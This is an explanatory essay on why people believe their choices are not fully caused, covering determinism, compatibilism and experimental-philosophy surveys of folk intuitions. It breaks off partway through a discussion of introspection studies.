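# The belief in ultimate self-control: why people think their choices are not fully caused, and whether they could be right

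## Ordinary self-control and ultimate self-control

Free will is the traditional name for a significant kind of control over one's own actions. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what this control consists in, whether human beings have it, and whether praise and blame depend on it. In daily life, hardly anyone doubts that they have some control of this kind. Many people also hold a stronger belief, that when they choose, nothing earlier in the world, their brain or even their own character settles what they will do, so the act begins with them. Philosophers study whether anyone could have this ultimate control, and psychologists study why people believe they have it.

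Anna has a quick temper. At a meeting, a colleague tells her in front of everyone that her work is careless. Her face goes hot, and she thinks of a good retort. She also notices that she is angry, and remembers promising herself after her last quarrel never to answer an insult on the spot. She counts to ten. By the end, the retort has lost most of its appeal, and she says nothing.

Anna exercised ordinary self-control, the capacity to check an impulse in the light of one's goals and reasons. The idea is at least as old as Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), he thought of freedom as a kind of self-mastery, in which reason guides, the spirited part of the soul supports reason, and the passions obey. Ordinary self-control does not require a break in causation. The insult made Anna angry, the anger was strong enough for her to notice it, noticing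 it reminded her of her promise, and the promise led her to start counting. Even if each step made the next inevitable, she still controlled her temper, and an employer could still use the episode to judge whether to trust her with difficult clients.

But why had Anna made that promise? Suppose her last quarrel had cost her a friend, and she minded because she grew up with a mother who thought friendship the main thing in life. She could count to ten where her brother would have shouted, because a teacher had drilled the trick into her and because her temper, though quick, was never as quick as his. These are ordinary answers, and they lead back, step by step, from Anna's decisions to a household and an inherited temperament that she didn't choose. She did make the promise herself, but she already cared about her friends when she made it.

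Aristotle ran into the same difficulty. He held that "the man is the father of his actions as of children", and that a person's present character comes partly from earlier choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this only moves the problem back to those choices, since the same man fathered them too.

A believer in ultimate control thinks that tracing Anna's choice back through its causes leaves something out. On this view, at some point in the chain, perhaps at the count of ten or on the evening of the promise, something was up to Anna in a way that nothing earlier settled.

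### Three claims in one belief

Put like that, the belief runs together three claims, and a person could accept one of them while rejecting another.

One is that Anna's alternatives were open. The ability to do otherwise is called leeway freedom. In *Metaphysics*, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009) compares a person making up her mind to a traveller hesitating at a fork in the road, and says that to have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks. The believer takes "able" strictly. Anna could have kept quiet, and she could also have lashed out, with the insult, the anger, the promise and everything else exactly as they were.

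The believer also claims that Anna was the origin of her silence, meaning that an explanation of the silence, followed back far enough, stops at her. Being the origin of one's actions in this way is called source freedom. Everyone agrees that the silence came from Anna in a weaker sense, since nobody physically stopped her from speaking.

The remaining claim concerns the character Anna acted from. Clarence Darrow, pleading for a young client in 1924, told the court, "He did not make himself." In one sense, that is plainly false of most adults. People shape themselves much as they plant gardens and write books, with help and never from scratch. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that determinism has no bearing on this. Anna did a little of it when she made her promise. The believer in ultimate self-control wants her to have shaped her character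 in a way that her upbringing and temperament don't fully explain. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument is meant to show that nobody can do this.

Ultimate control here means the supposed capacity to settle one's behaviour in a way that nothing outside one's control, including one's given character, has already settled. It is also called "superagency" or "contra-causal freedom", and the libertarian Robert Kane speaks of "ultimate responsibility". Nietzsche thought that the wish for it was a wish to be a *causa sui*, a cause of oneself, and called this "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". Metanexus' *Free Will* quotes this line but defends the traditional idea.

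The philosopher Alfred Mele also uses the term "ultimate control", but his condition is easier to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that an agent has such control over a decision only if no sufficient cause of it lay wholly outside the agent at any earlier time. Anna could meet this condition if it were a matter of chance whether her promise came to mind, even if everything after that followed inevitably. The belief that Anna has ultimate self-control requires more, because the things that must not have settled her decision include the character life gave her.

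A person may also be the source of a choice without having leeway. Harry Frankfurt proposed this kind of case in 1969. In Anna's version, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in her head that will make her decide to keep quiet if she shows any inclination to answer back. She shows none, so the device never does anything. It seems that Anna could not have answered back, and also that her silence was entirely her own. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require alternatives.

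His critics, Kane among them, ask how the device detects when to act. If the absence of an inclination to speak guarantees that Anna will decide on silence, her decision is determined, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that she is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, she could still have decided to speak. The dispute has continued for more than fifty years. Researchers who study popular belief therefore can't assume that a person who insists the silence was Anna's own also believes she could have done anything else.

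### Determined, fully caused, caused

The backward story does not prove that Anna had to keep quiet, but determinism would. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Philosophers usually say that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, logically entails a complete description of the world at any other time.

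Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, sets two conditions on what counts as a "state" of the world. A description of the world's state at one moment must not, by itself, have logical consequences for any other moment, and any observable change, such as Anna opening her mouth, must count as a change of state. Without the first condition, one could include tomorrow's events in today's description, and determinism would be true by definition.

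Determinism differs from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. In a deterministic world, Anna keeps quiet because she counted, and if she hadn't counted, she might well have snapped. Determinism also doesn't mean that anyone could predict the future, since no one inside the world could do the necessary computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could know.

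Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, is the view that at some point the past and the laws of nature leave more than one future possible. This could be so because some basic laws are laws of chance, or because the laws do not cover everything that happens. The claim is very modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a world where particles appear at random, but only once in a thousand years within a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but this makes no difference to anyone's meeting. So for Anna to have ultimate control over her silence, there must be indeterminism somewhere in the process that leads to it, and Anna must be the one who settles what the past left open.

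Three descriptions of that silence are easy to confuse:

- It was *not determined* if the same past and the same laws left room for her to speak.
- It was *not fully caused* if its causes, taken all together, were not enough to guarantee it. Her promise might have made silence nineteen times as likely as a retort, and a retort could still have followed.
- It was *uncaused* if nothing brought it about.

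Treating "not fully caused" as "uncaused" makes the belief look sillier than it need be. A silence that was not fully caused still had causes, and the promise can still explain it. Philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism is false. This is a reason to be wary of defining determinism as the thesis that prior events completely cause all events, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does. That definition works for most purposes, but determinism as defined above is about laws and what they entail, and it has implications for causation only given a further theory of what causes are.

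"Not determined" and "not fully caused" usually go together. They could differ if some causes followed no law, and some libertarians believe that a person is such a cause. Levy once expressed the libertarian idea by placing a self, rather than nothingness, at the start of a free decision, though he later had doubts about his wording. On this view Anna herself would cause her silence, so "contra-causal" is a poor name for it.

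A full cause is hard to define. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the start of a football match on television is enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, provided that no asteroid is about to hit the house, that the phone does not ring with terrible news, and so on without end. It is hard to say why that list should not include "provided that Ted does not decide against it". The causes nearest to an act also tend not to look like threats to self-control. Anna's anger, her promise and her fear of losing another friend look like her reasons for staying silent. If we instead explain her silence by the state of the world in 1900 plus the laws of nature, it starts to look like something that happened to her.

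### Why determinism looks like a threat

Van Inwagen's consequence argument is a precise version of that impression. His example is a judge who could spare a condemned man by raising his hand but, after calm deliberation, does not. The argument applies equally to Anna and her unspoken retort. Let P₀ describe the state of the world at some moment before Anna's birth, let L be all the laws of physics, and let P describe the state of the world when she kept quiet. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P. If Anna had spoken, P would have been false, so if she could have spoken, she could have made P false. Anyone who can make a conclusion false can also make false the conjunction of premises that entails it, so she could have made "P₀ and L" false. She could not have made P₀ false, because it concerns only the time before she was born, so she must have been able to make L false. But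 nobody can make a law of physics false. If a physicist were able to build a machine that sent protons faster than light, then "nothing travels faster than light" would not be a law, even if he never built it. Hence, if determinism is true, Anna could not have spoken.

The argument challenges leeway. Determinism threatens source freedom more directly, because it means the causes of Anna's silence run back to circumstances outside her control rather than beginning with her.

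David Lewis gave the best-known reply in 1981. He agreed that if Anna had spoken in a deterministic world, something else would have had to be different, most likely a tiny departure from the actual laws shortly before her decision. It follows only that she can do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken. Lewis saw nothing incredible in that ability. It would be incredible if she could break a law or cause one to break, but that does not follow.

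Critics object that Lewis attributes this kind of ability too readily. His account does not rule out that an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself even to choose to go outside is still able to go outside, which seems wrong. Lewis needs an account of ability that separates the agoraphobic from Anna, and later compatibilists' accounts have met similar objections. The consequence argument is therefore open to dispute, but anyone who wants both determinism and leeway still needs an adequate account of ability.

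Libertarianism is one of three positions on the problem, and is unrelated to the political view of that name. It holds that people have free will and that they could not have it if determinism were true. A libertarian must therefore hold that determinism is false, and that it is false where it matters for free will. Many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, as the first clear libertarian.

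Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. The Stoic Chrysippus argued that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choices, whatever caused them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind an action responds to reasons, for example whether Anna would have spoken up if silence had put someone in danger. Frankfurt and Gary Watson ask whether she acted on motives that she identifies with. Anna passes both tests if we fill in her story in the natural way. On either account, freedom requires only some developed form of ordinary self-control, so a person who believes in ultimate control believes in something that freedom does not require.

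Sceptics about free will think that nobody has it. Hard determinists think so because they accept determinism and believe that it rules out free will. Other sceptics think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. Krueger (2026) argues in *Free Will* that libertarian free will does not and cannot exist, and that compatibilism hinders scientific progress. A sceptic can still admire Anna's restraint and hope that her brother learns it. But sceptics usually deny that she deserves praise simply for showing it, apart from any good the praise might do. Spinoza rejected free will outright, but he still thought people could have a degree of self-determination, which grows as true ideas come to govern their emotions.

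## How many people believe that choices are not fully caused

Philosophers long relied on their own impressions, or their students', to say what ordinary people believe about free will. Robert Kane wrote that in his experience most people start out as "natural incompatibilists". The compatibilist Daniel Dennett thought that people who hold someone responsible do not care whether that person could have done otherwise. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have instead asked members of the public to read short stories about determined worlds and answer questions about the people in them.

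Their surveys cover two questions that discussions of the results often confuse. The first is whether our choices are undetermined. For example, could Anna have answered back, given the same insult, anger and promise? The indeterminist intuition is the untutored judgement that she could have, because nothing before her choice made it inevitable. The second question is whether responsibility requires our choices to be undetermined. If Anna's silence was inevitable, does she still deserve any credit for it?

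Someone may say that Anna could have answered back, and also that she would deserve the credit whether or not she could have. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, points out that most of his fellow compatibilists don't care whether human choices are determined, since for them freedom depends on how a choice comes about. So only answers to the question about Anna's alternatives can show how many people believe that choices are not fully caused. Most research has asked about credit instead.

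### Two universes

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked both questions. They had undergraduates at the University of Utah imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, in a chain going back to the beginning of the universe. John decides to have French fries for lunch, and given what came before, he had to make that decision. Universe B works the same way except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but earlier events do not completely cause her decision. She could have chosen something else even if everything before her decision had been exactly the same.

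Over 90% of the students then chose Universe B as more like ours. At face value, they believed in undetermined choice. This isn't yet a belief in ultimate control, because the description of Universe B leaves open what settles Mary's decision and where her character came from.

Each student then answered one more question about Universe A. Some read about Bill, who wants to be with his secretary and kills his wife and three children by rigging the basement so that the house burns down while he is travelling for work. Of these students, 72% said that Bill is fully morally responsible. Other students read nothing about Bill and were asked whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. The two majority answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either.

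To check whether the students who read about Bill had lost track of which universe he lived in, Nichols and Knobe shortened his story to one sentence, in which he stabs his family to death. Half the students still said that he could be fully responsible, while 14% said this of people in Universe A in general. The comparison included only 41 people.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference. To test this, they wrote one story about a man who stalks and rapes a stranger and another about a man who cheats on his taxes. When the stories took place in Universe A, a clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, and most said that the tax cheat could not. When they took place in Universe B, most people held both men responsible. So in Universe A, most people assigned responsibility only when they had a particular person to think about and his crime was shocking.

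One explanation is that people believe responsibility requires undetermined choice, but emotion distorts their judgement and they forget this when they read about something horrible. Another is that people normally use emotion to judge responsibility, and the abstract question draws out a theory they seldom use. Nichols and Knobe lean towards the first because it better explains why judgements of the tax cheat's responsibility depended so heavily on which universe he lived in, but they do not consider the matter settled. When they told 19 people that the general principle conflicted with the verdict on Bill and asked them to choose, ten kept the principle and nine kept the verdict.

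### The robbery that a computer foretold

*Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) found that most participants saw no conflict between determinism and responsibility. Participants read about a supercomputer that can deduce the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank on 26 January 2195, and he does. Afterwards, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said that he was to blame.

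Participants gave much the same answers when the man in the story saved a child from a burning building or went jogging instead of committing the robbery. The result also held when the researchers replaced the computer scenario with a universe that starts over again and again, with the same beginning and the same laws, and always turns out the same way. Nahmias concludes from this work that between two thirds and four fifths of people think that agents in determined worlds act freely and responsibly. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) concluded that philosophers should not assume that incompatibilism is the common-sense view.

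Natural compatibilism is the claim that most people are compatibilists before they encounter any philosophy. Its opponents defend natural incompatibilism. Neither view is directly about whether people think their own choices are undetermined, and a natural compatibilist can accept that nearly everyone thinks this.

Nahmias objected to the description of determinism given to the Utah students. It says that Mary, in Universe B, could have decided differently, but it doesn't say whether John could have in Universe A. The summary says that decisions in Universe B do not have to happen the way they do, which suggests that decisions in Universe A do have to, and that nothing there could ever have been otherwise. Determinism doesn't imply that, since the past might have been different, and then John might have had the salad.

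Nahmias suspected that many students chose Universe B because people there could do something else, without thinking much about how completely their decisions were caused. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues reply in *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?* that later experiments dropped the wording about what had to happen and still found mostly incompatibilist answers. They add that other researchers got the same pattern by asking about free will or blame instead of "full" responsibility. Those experiments were about responsibility, so they answer Nahmias's worry about responsibility better than his worry about which universe is ours.

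### What readers add to the story

A survey about a determined world is informative only if the people taking it imagine such a world. Each side in the dispute has claimed that participants in the other side's studies did not imagine one.

*Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, by Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, argues that the apparent compatibilists misread the story. Readers always fill in details that a story leaves out, usually harmlessly. But someone who is convinced that people's choices are open may imagine an open choice where the story has ruled it out. A person who makes this mistake, called intrusion, can call Jeremy free without having any opinion about whether freedom is possible in a determined world.

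Their experiment, with 1,296 people in the United States, reused the stories of the supercomputer and the repeating universe. Some versions replaced Jeremy with a robot, and others described no particular action. The analysis included only people who had agreed with a restatement of what made the story deterministic. Participants rated from 0 to 100 the chance that the person or robot would do something other than what the story had fixed. The right answer is 0. Half the participants gave a higher rating in the stories about a particular action, and 64% did in the versions without one.

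People who saw some chance of a different outcome were more likely to attribute free will. In the stories about a particular action, 52% of them did so, compared with 27% of those who saw no chance. In the general versions, the figures were 45% and 13%. Among those who saw no chance in the stories about human beings, 39% said that the agent was free. So about half of the apparent support for natural compatibilism in the original supercomputer study may come from people who did not take the determinism seriously. The 39% are still a sizeable minority, and they did seem to understand that Jeremy's robbery was certain.

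A compatibilist can say that the slider measured something else, because people who say that Jeremy could have done otherwise may mean that he would have if he had wanted to, which is true in a determined world. Nadelhoffer and colleagues answer that the same is true of the robot, yet people gave the robot a smaller chance of departing from the script. This seems right, but the measure is very strict, since a participant who set the slider to 1 counts as having made the mistake. Someone who rates Jeremy's chances above zero may also doubt the computer's prediction rather than the determinism. Intrusion was more common with the supercomputer than with the repeating universe, where there is no prediction to distrust.

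Defenders of natural compatibilism say, in turn, that many incompatibilists misunderstand determinism. Some make a mistake called bypassing, which is to think determinism means that beliefs, desires and decisions make no difference to what people do. Anna's promise to herself would then have had nothing to do with her silence. Others confuse determinism with fatalism and think that John will eat French fries whatever he tries to do. Anyone who makes either mistake has a good reason other than determinism to deny that John is responsible for his lunch.

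In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis tested for all three mistakes. They gave the two-universe story to 292 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A third of them rated four bypassing statements, such as that what people in Universe A want and believe has no effect on what they do. Another third rated four fatalist statements, and the rest rated four intrusion statements, such as that John had a slight chance of choosing something else. Of the people who rated each set, 98% agreed with at least one bypassing statement, 95% with at least one fatalist statement, and 67% with at least one intrusion statement. All the participants had passed the simple comprehension check that earlier studies relied on.

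Failing people for a single slip across four statements is harsh, and some of the statements are debatable. For example, van Inwagen understands determinism, but he might well agree with the bypassing statement that it isn't up to John whether he eats fries. However, when the researchers averaged each person's answers over the four statements, the failure rates were still 91% for bypassing, 90% for fatalism and 57% for intrusion.

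Of these mistakes, bypassing and fatalism make natural incompatibilism look more popular than it is. They can also inflate the number of people who seem to believe in undetermined choice. A student who thinks that nobody's wishes matter in Universe A will naturally say that our world is more like Universe B, even if she has no view on whether her wishes leave her choices open. Intrusion makes natural compatibilism look more popular than it is. But it is also evidence for the indeterminist intuition, since it is hard to see why people would keep adding open choices to a story that excludes them unless they took such choices for granted. Intrusion could also cause surveys to miss some people who believe in undetermined choice, because a person who thinks that John had a real chance of ordering something else may see no difference between Universe A and our own world.

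The data show only some of this clearly. In the two-universe study, agreement with the intrusion statements correlated at 0.81 with saying that people in Universe A can have free will, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because saying that the choice was open to John is close to saying that he was free. Bypassing had only a weak link with denying free will (−0.16), which could be due to chance, and fatalism had none. With the supercomputer story, the correlation for bypassing was much stronger (−0.53), although fewer people made the mistake.

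### Whether there is a belief to count

Nadelhoffer and colleagues also repeated the question about which universe is ours, but their participants split almost evenly, unlike those in Utah. Of the 292 participants, 150 chose Universe B and 142 chose Universe A. Half said that people in Universe A can have free will, and 58% said that they can be blameworthy. The question about our universe was the same as in the original study, but the question about blame replaced one about full responsibility. The participants were adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, rather than undergraduates, which may account for some of the difference in results.

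An older experiment by Nahmias had also found opinion divided. He asked 99 students to imagine that the universe starts over again and again from the same conditions, with the same laws. Would a bolt of lightning hit the same tree every time? Would a woman who chose vanilla ice cream over chocolate choose it every time, and would a woman who decided to steal a necklace always steal it? The students answered in nearly the same way for all three:

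| Event | The same every time | Not the same every time | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning hits the tree | 42 | 49 | 8 |
| Woman chooses vanilla | 36 | 52 | 11 |
| Woman steals the necklace | 36 | 55 | 8 |

About half the students thought the choices could turn out differently, but most of these thought the same of the lightning. Only nine of the 99 said the lightning would always strike the tree while the choices might vary. Nahmias thinks people expect variation from anything complicated, including the weather and other people. If so, many of those who say that choices are undetermined aren't claiming that humans have a special power. He acknowledges that some students may have answered no about the lightning because the question asked whether everything would be the same, and "everything" includes what people do.

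People also differ in what they mean when they say they could have chosen otherwise. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, by Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, reports that when Nahmias and his collaborators asked about this directly, 35% said they could have done so with everything at the moment of choice exactly the same, and 62% said only if something had been different. In their own experiments, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves told participants that people in a determined world could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different. After being told this, participants gave mostly incompatibilist answers.

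The share of people who believe that choices are undetermined therefore runs from about half to more than nine in ten, depending on who is asked and how. One explanation is that many people have no settled view. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer argue for something close to this. They gave each of 556 people one of seven standard stories from the literature and tested whether they could draw three correct conclusions from it, each of which avoids a mistake about determinism. Sixteen people, or 3%, got all three right, and 190 got none. Murray and colleagues infer that people seem to lack a working grasp of determinism, so their judgments about determined worlds are weak evidence of whether they are compatibilists.

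Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, disagrees. He thinks that when people say beliefs and values would make no difference in a determined universe, researchers should accept that they mean it. In his view, these answers show that people hold a very extreme theory of what determinism would do to human action, which is a clue to how they think of persons. He thinks rewriting the stories until people sound more like philosophers would only hide this.

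Murray replied under Knobe's post that the answers are inconsistent as well as extreme. In one of his team's studies, a fair number of people agreed that it makes no sense to say the man in the story made his own choice, that he will do the deed no matter what, and also that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to do it. Knobe answered that people may have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, and not be bothered by them. Murray granted that inconsistency alone doesn't prove that people lack the concept, and neither knew what evidence would settle the question.

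If Murray is right, a figure such as 90% measures how people react to a paragraph about John and Mary. On Knobe's reading, it measures a belief, though one mixed up with a mistaken idea of what determinism involves. Either way, people may still have the indeterminist intuition, because someone can assume that Anna could have spoken without any idea of what it would mean for the whole universe to be determined.

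### Other countries and other ages

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. In a 2010 study, Sarkissian and colleagues gave the two-universe story to 231 university students in four places to find out whether the pattern is limited to Americans. They asked every student the question about our universe and the abstract question about responsibility.

| Sample | Students | Our universe is like Universe B | Nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible |
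|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% |

Majorities in every sample said that our universe is the undetermined one and that responsibility requires an undetermined universe. The differences between the samples were not statistically significant, which Sarkissian and colleagues interpret as striking agreement. But with 40 students in Hong Kong and 55 in India, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and those two samples differed by twenty percentage points on the question about our universe. All the participants were students, and those in India and Hong Kong took the survey in English at universities that teach in English. Sarkissian and colleagues acknowledge that people with less exposure to Western ideas might answer differently. The study used the same description of the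 two universes as the Utah experiment, so the same worries about bypassing and fatalism apply.

Among the students who thought our universe is determined, 61% said that people in such a universe can be fully responsible, whereas most of the students who did not think so said that they cannot. Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that someone who came to accept determinism would probably not stop holding people responsible. It is equally possible that some students found determinism easier to accept because they already thought people could be responsible in a determined universe.

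A much larger survey, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019), covered only responsibility and freedom. Its 5,268 participants came from twenty countries and answered in sixteen languages. About half of them read about Bill in a determined universe, this time in a story involving a bomb. After the researchers excluded those who had misread the story, 47% of the remaining 1,645 said Bill acted freely. Even so, people on average blamed him (4.67 on a scale from 1 to 7) and thought he deserved punishment (5.04).

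The other half read a version of Frankfurt's case. Scientists with a chip in Martin's brain will make him kill his friend Adam if he decides against it, but he kills Adam on his own and they never step in. Of these participants, 82% said that Martin acted freely. In Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, people saw Martin as freer than Bill and more to blame. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they blamed the two men about equally. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that Asian participants tend to explain people's behaviour by their circumstances, and so care less whether a killing began with the killer. The researchers did not measure how participants explain behaviour, and the two stories differ in other ways, such as the motive for the murder.

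The survey's most informative result about undetermined choice is that the researchers had to exclude 31% of those who read about Bill, because these readers denied that earlier events had brought about the murder and that it had to happen, although the story said so. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute this partly to a strong conviction that the real world is not determined. They never asked whether our own universe is like Bill's, so their survey can't confirm that the indeterminist intuition is as common elsewhere as Sarkissian and colleagues found. The exclusions probably removed many of the people who hold that intuition most firmly, so the 47% is a poor guide to what everyone in those countries thinks.

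Another finding makes it harder to attribute incompatibilist answers to carelessness. Among participants who passed the comprehension check, those who solved more of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers were slightly less likely to say that Bill acted freely or deserved blame. The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.16 for freedom, but it also held in Asia.

The intuition appears early in life, at least among Americans. Nichols and Knobe describe an earlier experiment in which Nichols asked children and adults about a girl stealing a candy bar and a pot of water coming to the boil. They were asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world had been the same right up to that moment. Both children and adults were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal. This contrasts with the near-identical answers about lightning and necklaces,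 and Nahmias attributes the difference to boiling water being much simpler than the weather.

Beliefs about choice may depend on where a person grows up. Hannikainen and colleagues cite research which found that, between the ages of four and eleven, children in the United States become more convinced that a person can choose to break a social rule, for example by making a classmate cry. Children in Nepal showed no such change. However, someone could believe that people can defy a rule and still think that every choice is fully caused.

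Sarkissian and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation for the agreement they found among students in four countries. People may be born with a way of thinking about morality that includes the idea of undetermined choice, or they may pick it up from some experience common to people everywhere.

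## The causes of choice that we do not notice

People everywhere make choices without seeing everything that led up to them. Spinoza, in *Ethics*, thought this was enough to explain why they believe they are free. In the appendix to the first part, he starts from two facts that he expected everyone to grant. People are born ignorant of the causes of things, and they seek their own advantage and know this. So they are aware of wanting and deciding, but they do not think, "even in their dreams", of the causes that disposed them to want and decide.

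Spinoza illustrated the idea in a 1674 letter to G. H. Schuller. He imagined a stone that is knocked into motion and gains the power of thought while it is moving. The stone knows that it is trying as hard as it can to keep going, but it knows nothing about the knock. Spinoza wrote that such a stone would believe it kept moving only because it wanted to. Thomas Hobbes had already made much the same point about a spinning top, as Kissel (2019) recounts in *On Libertarianism as an Explanatory Hypothesis*. Spinoza's human examples include a baby who wants milk and a drunk who is sure that he is speaking his mind. The drunk is the best example because by morning he can name a cause that he could not see the night before.

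Melamed (2017) argues in *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will* that, for Spinoza, people believe they are free because they have desires and make decisions, are conscious of them, and do not know what shaped them. On this reading, all three conditions are necessary and together they are sufficient. An ordinary stone does not believe it is free because it has no thoughts, and presumably a thinking stone that remembered being knocked into motion would not believe it either.

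Spinoza also explained why experience does not rid people of the belief. He thought that people often fail to master their desires, and take the worse course even when they see the better one. But some desires are so weak that the memory of something else can easily outweigh them, which gives people the impression that they are in control. Anna's silence closely fits this account, because the memory of her promise outweighed her wish to answer back. Spinoza could agree that she held her tongue, but he would add that she did not notice what had made the wish so weak or what had brought the promise to mind.

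David Hume also thought that people make a mistake here, but explained it differently. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote of "a false sensation or experience even of the liberty of indifference", meaning the freedom to go either way with everything else the same. On his theory of causation, nobody can detect necessity in an event itself. It lies in the mind of an observer, who sees what came before and feels drawn to expect what comes next. A friend who knew Anna's history might have predicted her silence with some confidence, but Anna was busy keeping silent, not predicting it, so she felt no necessity.

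Hume also noticed how people try to prove their liberty. If a friend insisted that Anna could not help keeping quiet, she might shout just to show that she could. On Hume's account, her wish to show this would then cause the shout.

Both explanations leave out the step from not knowing what determined a choice to believing that nothing did. If Anna is unaware of what determined her silence, she will not believe that any particular thing determined it, but she may still suppose that something did. In the same way, a man who does not know what his neighbour ate for breakfast does not conclude that the neighbour ate nothing.

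### The missing premise

Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if one would have seen it if it were. Someone who looks around a room and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but someone who sees no flea should not be so sure that there are none. Spinoza's explanation works only if people think they would notice the causes of their choices if there were any.

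Shaun Nichols, who ran the two-universe study with Joshua Knobe, made this assumption explicit in an article of 2012, *The Indeterminist Intuition*, and again in his book *Bound* (2015). He argued that people presume by default that they know what influences their decisions. May, in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Bound*, puts the premise briefly: people implicitly and wrongly think that they could tell if their decisions were determined. If Anna spelled out her reasoning, it would go like this:

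1. If something had determined my silence, I would have noticed it when I looked.
2. I looked, and I found my anger, my promise and my fear of losing another friend, none of which made silence inevitable.
3. So nothing determined my silence.

Nichols offers two models of how the belief arises. In one, people reach it by introspection, looking inward at their own decisions and drawing the conclusion Anna draws. In the other, as May summarizes it, people develop the notion of choice while assuming that the world is undetermined, because they think they would know if it were determined. Openness would then be part of the idea of choosing before anyone reasoned about a particular decision. Manuel Vargas, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that the belief has the same defect on both models, since introspection is a poor guide to the causes of decisions. Nichols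 thinks people have an "explanatory compulsion" to suppose that every event has a cause when they explain the rest of the world. In his view, the philosophical problem of free will comes from the conflict between this compulsion and what people conclude about their own choices.

Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, calls explanations of this kind the "Spinozan strategy" and notes that they assume little about experience. They require only that a choice does not feel necessitated, not that it positively feels unnecessitated. Supporters of the strategy doubt whether anyone could say what that feeling would be like.

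In the philosopher Richard Holton's version, experience is even less mistaken. As Kissel describes it, unconscious processes determine a choice, and the beliefs and desires that a person can find by looking inward do not. Anna would be right that her promise did not determine her choice. Her mistake would be to infer that nothing else did.

### How much introspection misses

Anna's first step is doubtful if people regularly fail to notice what influences them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that they do. In one of the experiments it describes, volunteers took a dummy pill and then electric shocks of increasing strength. The researchers told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are common effects of being shocked. They told others to expect numb feet, itching and a slight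 headache. According to *Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011), the first group, who could blame the pill for their palpitations, accepted four times as much shock on average.

Interviewers then asked them why they had taken so much electric shock. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the 12 people interviewed said they had put their symptoms down to the pill.

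Nisbett and Wilson also had people memorise pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of laundry detergent. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. In another study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The stockings were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

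These results don't show that the hidden influences determined what people did. Word pairs like "ocean-moon" raised the share of expected answers from about 10% to 20%, so most people still said something else. But Anna needs introspection to detect whatever would have determined her silence, and it failed to detect an influence that made people accept four times as much shock.

### Why people overrate what they see

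A person who knew how poor introspection is would not reason as Anna does. Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people don't know this. Kozuch and Nichols tested that assumption in five experiments, most of them with students at the University of Arizona.

The students did not think that people can always tell what is happening in their own minds. In the first experiment, 32 of them read about people like John, who is deciding to go outside. Some read that John does not know *that* he is deciding, although he is paying close attention to his thoughts, and others read that he does not know *why*. Across four such stories, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that this could really happen. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the "that" version and 5.34 for the "why" version. For decisions alone, the "why" version averaged 5.2.

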